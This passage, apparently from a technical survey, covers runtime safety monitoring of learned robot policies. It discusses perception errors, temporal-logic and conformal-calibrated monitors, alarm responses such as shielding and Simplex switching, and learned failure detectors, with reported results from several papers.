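Suppose the gripper must always stay more than 20 cm from a person's hand. A detector finds the hand in each image, and software computes its distance from the gripper. If that distance is never wrong by more than 3 cm, the margin is also wrong by at most 3 cm, by the same argument as for a noisy force sensor. The monitor can therefore report that the requirement is met if the estimated margin is 4 cm, but not if it is 2 cm.

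Detectors also make errors that have no such limit. If the detector misses the hand, the rule "every detected hand is more than 20 cm away" passes because the list of hands is empty. If it mistakes a glove for a hand, the rule can fail with nobody there. One false detection is enough to break an "always" rule or satisfy an "eventually" rule. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a phantom hand near the gripper, a 520-frame rollout has a 99.5% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, errors in neighbouring frames tend to be alike, so false alarms would be fewer but longer. An engineer can require several detections in a row before an alarm, but this delays the warning.

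The monitor can't measure these errors directly because it doesn't have the true position of the hand. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes indirect checks, such as comparing the detector with another sensor, comparing its output over time, and examining how the network reached its decision.

### Rules about detected objects

STL works on a fixed list of signals, but the number of objects in view keeps changing. Researchers first handled this by adding phrases such as "for every detected object" to the logic. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a live monitor, run on a simulated car, that reads the output of an object detector and a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame. One rule requires that any object detected well inside the image with more than 80% confidence also appear in the previous frame with more than 70% confidence.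 Checking this rule took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects in view and 540 with ten.

In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) added regions and spatial relations to create spatio-temporal perception logic, which they use on recordings. An engineer can require every three-dimensional box around an object to contain at least one laser-scanner point, or every new object to get a class within a second and then keep it. In one recorded street scene, a detected cyclist was reclassified as a pedestrian within two frames, which breaks the second rule. They connect this kind of error to a 2018 accident in which an Uber vehicle's sensors detected a pedestrian, but its software could not classify her consistently and so could not predict her path.

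These rules can be checked without the true positions. However, they only test whether the detector is consistent, so a detector that misses the hand in every frame passes them all.

### Predicting margins from images

Hoxha and colleagues leave out the object detector. They train a network to predict margins from the last four images, then use conformal prediction to bound its errors. Their examples have seven predicates, including the clearance in several directions and a speed margin. They compare two monitors:

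- The rolling monitor predicts the seven current predicate values at each step and stores them. For a formula that looks back 16 steps, it combines the latest 17 predictions.
- The semantic monitor predicts the margins of whole sub-formulas, such as "the space ahead has been clear throughout the last 16 steps". With seven predicates, five window lengths, and a choice of "always" or "at some point", it predicts 70 values.

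The semantic monitor can then evaluate any formula that joins those 70 sub-formulas with "and" and "or", without retraining. The rolling monitor can also handle deeper nesting, because it keeps the individual values.

A single calibration can cover all these formulas because they use only minimums and maximums. Suppose the network predicts margins of 0.9 m ahead, 0.5 m on the left and 1.4 m on the right, and the allowance for each is 0.3 m. The lower bounds are then 0.6, 0.2 and 1.1 m. If these are correct, "clear ahead and on the left" has a margin of at least 0.2 m, and "clear on the left or the right" has a margin of at least 1.1 m. Raising an input to a minimum or maximum never lowers the result, so correct lower bounds on the parts always give a correct lower bound on the formula. Minimums and maximums also don't enlarge errors, as shown earlier, so the network overestimates no formula's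 margin by more than 0.3 m.

Calibration therefore only has to make the bounds on all the parts hold at the same time. The single-score method from the previous section does this if each run's score is its largest scaled overestimate across all the parts. The 90% confidence then applies to every formula in the family at once, however many there are. As before, the formulas must not contain "not".

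Hoxha and colleagues' published results use a smaller allowance that covers only the parts one formula needs, so each 90% figure applies to one formula rather than to the whole family. If the formula changes, the allowance has to be recalculated from stored errors, but no new data is needed.

### Short and long windows

In the first test, a simulated robot crosses a junction while three pedestrians approach. The monitor receives 64 × 64 pixel overhead images with added fog, noise and compression. The rule in the table requires the space ahead to have been clear throughout the window, which was true at almost every moment.

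| Window (steps back) | Rolling: allowance | Rolling: moments certified safe | Semantic: allowance | Semantic: moments certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 98.6% | 0.33 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 95.8% | 0.39 | 96.7% |
| 16 | 2.25 | 60.0% | 0.56 | 87.4% |

At 16 steps, the rolling monitor's allowance must cover the worst of 17 errors. The worst error often falls on a moment that doesn't determine the minimum, so much of the allowance is unnecessary. The semantic monitor predicts the minimum itself, so its allowance needs to cover only one error. The minimum is harder to learn, which probably explains why the semantic monitor has the larger allowance for the shortest window.

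The second test used 8.8-second recordings of real traffic from Waymo. The allowances at 16 steps were 2.94 for the rolling monitor and 1.91 for the semantic one. Hoxha and colleagues drew the images as small bird's-eye pictures from the recorded positions instead of using camera footage. Neither test therefore includes problems such as an arm hiding the pot from the camera.

Calibration also requires the true margins, which here came from 1,000 simulated runs or 1,066 traffic recordings. For a robot arm in a real kitchen, someone would have to measure these margins with extra equipment, or calibrate in simulation and allow for the distribution shift.

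### How a 98.5% record can miss a third of the danger

One of the Waymo rules concerns a car's speed over the last four steps and holds about 96% of the time. The semantic monitor certified 85.0% of moments as safe, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct. But it certified 31.9% of the unsafe moments as safe.

Of every 1,000 moments, about 40 are unsafe. The monitor certifies 850 as safe, but 1.5% of those, or 12.75, are unsafe. It therefore wrongly certifies about 31.9% of the unsafe moments (12.75 out of 40).

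An average guarantee allows this, as with rare violations in the previous section. At 90% confidence, the lower bound may be too high at 100 of every 1,000 moments, which could include all 40 unsafe ones. The monitor's 12.75 wrong certificates are well within that limit.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, give a general formula for this in medical screening, where the concern is clearing ill patients without a human review. If a share π of cases are dangerous and the permitted error is α, average coverage guarantees correct coverage for at least this share of the dangerous cases:

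max(0, 1 − α/π)

For the speed rule, α is 0.10 and π is 0.04, so the guaranteed share is zero. To guarantee that the monitor misses at most 10% of unsafe moments, α would have to be 0.004, which means 99.6% confidence and requires at least 249 calibration runs. Hoxha and colleagues had enough runs, but with the smaller α the allowance would grow and the monitor would certify fewer moments.

Engineers can't detect the problem from the size of the allowance either. The rolling monitor's allowance for the speed rule was only slightly larger, at 2.25 compared with 2.11, but it certified 10.4% of the unsafe moments, about a third as many. To compare monitors, engineers therefore need the share of unsafe moments that each one certifies.

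### Calibrating on unsafe cases

A more direct remedy is to calibrate only on unsafe cases. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this to limit a warning system's miss rate to a chosen ε with as few as 1/ε examples, or about ten for a 10% miss rate. The paper applies the method to a driver warning system and a robot grasping task.

For the speed rule, picking one random moment from each of the 1,066 calibration recordings would yield about 43 unsafe moments. The engineer would set the threshold at the 40th smallest of the network's predicted margins for those moments. If the monitor gives an all-clear only when the predicted margin is above that threshold, it misses at most 10% of unsafe moments on average.

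The drawback is more false alarms. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model the view from a simulated car with the planned path drawn on it, and asks whether following the path would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds. The table gives results for two models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, with a target of flagging 90% of unsafe paths.

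| Method | Unsafe paths flagged (Qwen, Cosmos) | Safe paths flagged (Qwen, Cosmos) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6%, 39.1% | 0.3%, 1.9% |
| One calibration for all paths | 70.9%, 66.7% | 15.4%, 11.9% |
| Separate calibration for unsafe paths | 89.6%, 88.4% | 51.8%, 44.5% |

Separate calibration comes close to the target, but the monitor then raises an alarm on about half of the safe paths. A car that braked at every alarm would be hardly usable. Better predictions would reduce the false alarms, whereas moving the threshold to reduce them would make the monitor miss more unsafe paths.

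Engineers can combine the miss rate with the policy's failure rate, as in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025). If a policy becomes unsafe in 2% of runs and the warning system misses 10% of those, 0.2% of runs become unsafe without a warning. This figure is an average, so it may not hold in particular conditions, such as dim kitchens. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

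### Covering the whole run

The results so far from Hoxha and colleagues apply to one randomly chosen moment in each run. The researchers also calibrate on each run's worst error, as in the previous section, so that the bound holds at every moment of a run with 90% confidence. The table shows the share of moments that the monitors could still certify.

| Rule and monitor | Random moment | Whole run |
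|---|---|---|
| Waymo, speed, 4 steps, semantic | 85.0% | 52.0% |
| Waymo, speed, 4 steps, rolling | 71.9% | 46.1% |
| Waymo, clear ahead and on both sides, 4 steps, semantic | 76.8% | 32.6% |
| Junction, clear ahead, 16 steps, semantic | 87.4% | 36.5% |

Neither monitor gave a wrong certificate in these whole-run tests, so the larger allowance removed the missed unsafe moments. The guarantee doesn't ensure this result, because the bound may fail in 10% of runs, and if unsafe runs are rare, they could all fall within that 10%.

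The length of the window no longer affects the rolling monitor's allowance, because the allowance already covers the worst error in the whole run. For a clear space ahead on the Waymo data, it is 4.27 for windows of 1, 4 and 16 steps. At 16 steps, the rolling monitor certifies 65.5% of moments, compared with 40.7% for the semantic monitor. Hoxha and colleagues write that the rolling monitor regains the advantage on both benchmarks under this guarantee, but at the simulated junction it certified slightly fewer moments than the semantic monitor on all five rules they report.

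### Using reference images as predicates

Some conditions are easier to show than to measure. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) let an engineer define a predicate with reference images, such as pictures of a gripper holding a cup. An encoder, a network trained earlier on many images, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings. The predicate "the scene looks like one of the reference images" has the margin

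ε − min d(z, g), over all reference embeddings g

where z is the embedding of the current image, d measures the distance between two embeddings, and ε is a threshold. The usual rules for "and", "always" and the other operators then apply. For a scene that the robot must avoid, the engineer reverses the sign.

In one of their examples, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the rule requires that the object always remain ungrasped. In four successive frames, the distance to the nearest reference is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting these distances from the threshold of 0.409 gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018, so the rule fails in the fourth frame, when the gripper has closed on the object. The margins have no physical unit, so an engineer can't convert 0.006 into millimetres. A different encoder would also give different numbers.

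The threshold decides what counts as similar, and Kapoor and colleagues set it in two ways, both using runs with known labels. The first picks the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances missed detections against false ones:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of misses. The second method, which is conformal, takes the largest distance at which the condition truly held in each calibration run and ranks these distances to set a threshold. With a permitted error of 10%, in at least 90% of new runs the threshold detects every frame where the condition holds.

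If the condition is a danger, this limits the share of runs with a missed danger, unlike the speed monitor's guarantee. If the condition is a goal, a looser threshold makes the monitor more likely to report success too early. In a test with a simulated car, the conformal threshold raised the share of goal frames detected from 83% to 93%, but the share of detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. For a region the car had to avoid, it lowered the share detected from 94% to 92%, so the conformal threshold isn't always the more cautious choice.

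### Results on manipulation

Kapoor and colleagues compared their method with two others that measure how far an image's embedding is from those of successful runs. The table gives F1 scores on three simulated tasks.

| Method | Stacking | Sorting | Pick and place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference images, best-F1 threshold | 0.897 | 0.593 | 0.961 | 0.817 |
| Reference images, conformal threshold | 0.887 | 0.556 | 0.923 | 0.789 |
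| PCA-kmeans | 0.852 | 0.585 | 0.815 | 0.751 |
| logpZO | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.992 | 0.790 |

The average lead over logpZO is small and disappears with the conformal threshold. The stronger case for reference images is that they can be used in a formula, so a monitor can also check the order of events. In the pick-and-place task, the monitor got the order of grasping and placing right in all 24 test runs.

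On real recordings from DROID, a large dataset of robot manipulation, the method averaged an F1 of 0.813 over five tasks, compared with 0.390 for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B. This is weak evidence. The sample appears to be one episode per task, and Qwen2-VL-2B did better on the four-phase task, scoring 0.585 against 0.531. It is also a small model from 2024, and in *FailBench*, Navasardyan and colleagues found that even its successor of the same size scored 0.53, close to guessing.

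Stronger baselines exist. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise which phase of a task a robot is in. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 was right 74.7% of the time after seeing a few labelled examples, and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 52 labelled episodes reached 93.1%. The tasks and measures differ, so these numbers can't be used to rank the methods, but a fair test of reference images would include models like these.

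In Kapoor and colleagues' larger DROID test, the predicates themselves were often detected wrongly, which is a more basic problem. They calibrated on 10 episodes and tested on 15, using an encoder trained on DROID, an advantage that a robot in a new kitchen would not have. The "holding" predicate had an F1 of 0.666. The "released" predicate detected every true release, but only 16.2% of its detections were correct, and it agreed with the true labels in only 16.3% of frames. These figures imply that it reported a release in almost every frame. They explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go.

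They also report that the monitor found the correct order, holding and then releasing, in every episode. But they had chosen only episodes with that order, and a predicate that is almost always true will nearly always be true after a grasp. A fairer test would include episodes where the robot never lets go.

The camera was unnecessary in this case, because Kapoor and colleagues took the true labels from the gripper's position sensor, which a monitor on the robot could read directly. The monitor could also read the force for the stove rule from a force sensor and use images only for conditions that no other sensor measures, such as whether the pot is on the burner.

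## Acting on an alarm

An alarm helps only if the robot can still do something safe. On the stove, that means lifting the finger off the button. If this takes 0.2 seconds, the monitor has to raise the alarm within 0.3 seconds of the force passing 140 N, or the press will last longer than the half-second limit. The 280 N limit is harder to enforce. If the force jumps from 60 N to 300 N in one control step, the violation has already happened by the time the monitor gets the reading. The engineer has to prevent such spikes another way, for example by limiting how fast the finger approaches the button.

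Rules with "eventually" need deadlines early enough to leave time for a response. Huang and colleagues put a five-second limit on every "eventually" in their rules.

### Stopping or calling a person

The simplest response to an alarm is to ignore the policy and brake. This is safe only if the robot can stay where it stops without causing harm, which rules out stopping in the middle of a button press. An arm carrying a pot of boiling water may stop with the pot above someone's hand, and if the stop also cuts power to the gripper, the pot may fall. A drone that switches off its motors in the air falls, so it has to hover or land instead, which requires battery power and a working estimate of its position. The engineer therefore needs a safe response for each phase of the task, such as lowering the pot onto a clear surface before stopping.

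*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for VLAs whose alarm either ends the task or hands control to a person. That person needs time to notice the alarm, understand the scene and take over, and the robot has to stay safe until then. Handover therefore suits slow failures, such as a gripper that keeps missing a cup, better than fast ones, such as an arm swinging towards someone.

### How early the alarm has to come

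A robot moving at speed v, with a delay t before it starts to brake and a deceleration a, travels this far before it stops:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A gripper moving at 1 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², travels 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 m before it stops. If it must stay more than 20 cm from a person's hand, the alarm has to come at 75 cm, or at 78 cm if the distance estimate can be wrong by 3 cm.

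This assumes that the hand does not move towards the robot and that the policy does not accelerate the robot during the delay. The robot takes 0.8 seconds to stop, and a hand moving towards the robot at 1 m/s covers another 80 cm in that time. If the policy accelerates the robot at 2 m/s² during the delay, the robot reaches 1.6 m/s and needs 1.03 m to stop, almost twice the original distance.

A fixed threshold of 75 cm would make an arm nearly useless beside a person. The engineer can put the speed into the predicate instead:

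distance − 0.2 − 0.3v − v²/4 > 0

At 0.2 m/s, the alarm then comes at 27 cm. The 0.3 seconds must include every delay from the camera through the monitor to the brakes. Gentler braking needs more room. If a robot moving at 1 m/s has to brake at 1 m/s² to avoid spilling a cup, it travels 80 cm before stopping, including the distance covered during the delay. A predictive monitor can give some of this warning, but it is only as reliable as its forecasts.

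### Switching to a simple controller

The Simplex design from control engineering pairs a complex controller, here the learned policy, with one simple enough to verify. The policy normally runs the robot. Engineers prove that the simple controller keeps the robot safe starting from any state in a certain set, and a switch gives the simple controller control before the robot can leave that set. The proof doesn't have to cover the policy's network, which makes the design attractive for VLAs.

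For the stove, the simple controller might pull the finger straight back. A drone's controller might hover and then land. The switch has to allow for the worst command the policy could give before the next check, such as speeding up towards an obstacle. It also depends on the robot's state estimates. If the camera misses a hand, the switch may never act, or the simple controller may move the arm into the hand. Returning control to the policy is also risky, because the interrupted scene may look unlike anything in its training data.

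### Correcting the policy's commands

Shielding leaves the policy in control but changes commands that would break a rule. One common method uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The shield picks the permitted command closest to the policy's own, where "permitted" means that

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

For the hand rule, h is the distance minus 0.2 m. If the hand is still and the gripper approaches at speed u, the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second and a distance of 50 cm, the shield reduces a command of 1 m/s to 0.6 m/s. At 30 cm it allows 0.2 m/s, and at 20 cm it allows no further approach.

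If the hand moves towards the gripper at 0.3 m/s, the speed limit drops by 0.3 m/s. At 30 cm the limit is −0.1 m/s, so the arm has to back away. If a wall prevents this, no command satisfies the condition. The example also assumes that the arm reaches each commanded speed instantly. With the 0.3-second delay from before, the arm would overshoot the 20 cm limit, so the engineer would need a smaller α or a model that includes the delay.

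*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes a shield of this type that covers several links of the arm and works without retraining the policy. The shield also ran on a real SO-101 arm around a tracked moving hazard. Barrier functions can also include deadlines. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) enforces STL tasks with barrier functions that change over time. For example, the permitted region could shrink until only the goal remains at the deadline.

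Another option is to choose among the policy's own proposals. In *NL2SpaTiaL* (2025), the policy π0 proposes several short trajectories at each step, and a formula scores them before the robot moves. This doesn't help if every proposal breaks the rule. Generating several proposals also takes longer. According to *SAFE*, π0 takes 1.52 times as long to generate ten action samples as to generate one. For robots that plan in words, *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists Safety Chip, which checks proposed actions against temporal rules, blocks violations and prompts the model again.

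A shield can keep the robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. If the policy keeps commanding the arm to reach past a hand and the shield keeps blocking the motion, the arm may stay in place until the episode ends.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a violation. A monitor catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 runs, or about 50. Only about 15% of its alarms (9 of about 59) are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most 9 of the 990 runs, or about 0.9%.

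Tests with many failures hide this problem. If 500 of the 1,000 runs contained violations, the same monitor would give 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be correct.

A low share of correct alarms can still be acceptable, depending on the loss from each kind of error. The table compares three invented thresholds over the same 1,000 runs, with the loss from one false alarm as the unit. It leaves out losses from responding to correct alarms.

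| Alarm threshold | Violations caught | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 100 | If a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 of 10 | 10 | 50 | 410 | 4,010 |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 50 | 60 | 150 | 1,050 |
| Low | 10 of 10 | 198 | 198 | 198 | 198 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches three more violations but adds 40 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches one more violation but adds 148 false alarms, so a miss would have to be more than 148 times as bad.

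These figures assume that the response prevents every violation the monitor catches. If it works only half the time, the first break-even point doubles to about 27. The estimated downside of a false alarm should include any harm the response causes, such as a spilled cup, and the chance that operators start ignoring alarms. The catch rate is also uncertain when violations are rare. A monitor that caught 9 of 10 violations could have a true catch rate from about 55% to almost 100%.

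### Detectors that need no formula

Some researchers train a network to recognise failing runs instead of writing requirements. *SAFE* trains a small network on a VLA's internal activations, the numbers the VLA computes on the way to an action, from successful and failed rollouts. The small network produces a failure score at each step. Conformal prediction sets a threshold for this score that at most a chosen share of successful runs should ever cross. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, and the guarantee may not hold for tasks outside the calibration set.

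In simulation, the detector averaged 78 on tasks it had not trained on. On this scale, 50 is guessing and 100 means the detector gives every failed run a higher score than every successful one. The best alternative reached 74. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which trains only on successes. Its best-performing score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce unusually large values, which raise the score. When the best-performing score was picked separately for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an engineer has to choose a score before seeing the results.

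FAIL-Detect was less reliable when conditions changed. Xu and colleagues tested a real robot with a crumpled towel beside a spatula, or with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With thresholds calibrated under normal conditions, most versions of the detector became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that these successful runs were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been justified. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but this requires collecting those runs first.

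Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two detectors that also need no failed runs. One measures how far the policy's activations f are from their training average μ:

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Σ measures how much the activations normally vary, so a deviation of 5 counts as 25 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 10. The other detector compares successive action chunks. If the robot executes five of ten planned actions and then replans, the last five old actions and the first five new ones cover the same time steps. Lasting disagreement between them suggests that the policy keeps changing its plan.

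The table shows results for π0.5 on five real tasks. An alarm from either detector counts in the last two columns.

| Task | Failures caught by chunk disagreement | Failures caught by unusual activations | Failures caught by either | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 82% | 3% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 50% | 61% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 89% | 1% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 35% | 53% | 66% | 0% |
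| Mixer | 17% | 24% | 33% | 0% |

Combining the two detectors is more dependable than using either alone, but it also produces the false alarms of both. Seligmann and colleagues aimed for 5% false alarms per detector and calibrated on only 20 successful runs, so one unusual run can raise the threshold and hide real failures. They also warn that the method can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither its activations nor its plans look unusual.

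Lack of progress may reveal some of those failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines a check on action consistency with a vision-language model that monitors progress. In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) avoid the extra model by training a probe on π0.5's activations from successful demonstrations to estimate how much of the task remains. Their monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule.

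The table compares the probe with two versions of the SAFE detector on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. It shows the share of failures each had caught by different points in the episode, with false alarms held at 5%.

| Detector | By 25% | By 50% | By 75% | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, simple network | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

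The simple SAFE network caught the most failures but was often too late to help. Some alarms may have been late because the failures themselves happened late, since the table measures time from the start of the episode. If only 1% of runs failed, 11% of the probe's alarms would be correct, compared with 93% in this balanced test.

### Using formulas and learned detectors together

An alarm from a temporal-logic formula identifies the requirement the robot broke, so the robot can lift its finger after a force alarm or brake after a distance alarm. Learned detectors may notice failures that the formulas miss because nobody thought to write a rule for them, such as a towel folding the wrong way. But they don't identify which requirement the robot broke, so the response has to be general.

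These detectors are also designed to detect failed tasks, not unsafe successes. Since π0.5 pressed the stove button too hard in most of its successful rollouts, a detector trained on those rollouts would probably treat hard presses as normal. An engineer could use the force formula to remove the unsafe successes before training, but would still need the formula to check force while the robot runs.

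Kapoor and colleagues compared their reference-image formulas with logpZO but didn't test the two together, so the results don't show how many more failures a combination would catch. Combining them can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags a different 5% of safe runs, together they wrongly flag 10%.

### Turning written rules into guards

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns written laboratory rules into guards that check each command before a robot carries it out. A language model translates each rule into a fixed set of fields. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the fields name the two substances, the actions covered (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check and the response. Software then builds a monitor that can pass, modify or block a command. Blocking works well if the pour has not begun, but once liquid is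 flowing, the robot has to tilt the container back.

Yang and colleagues replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios. With correct, human-checked translations, the guards caught 54 of the unsafe scenarios and wrongly flagged 4 of the safe ones. They missed the other 16 because the software lacked a suitable type of monitor, such as one that tracks heat from a chemical reaction. With the model's own translations, the guards caught only 41 unsafe scenarios.

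The paper also reports that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%, but this compares an untuned translation model with the finished system, and the guards were running in both cases. A simulated pouring test with a weak policy gives a better idea of the guards' effect. The full system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and raised task success from 10% to 40%. A filter on the robot's workspace, joints and speed alone achieved 0.9 violations and 30% success, so much of the gain didn't depend on the translated rules. The guards also relied on the simulator to track what each container held, which a robot in a real laboratory would have to do itself.
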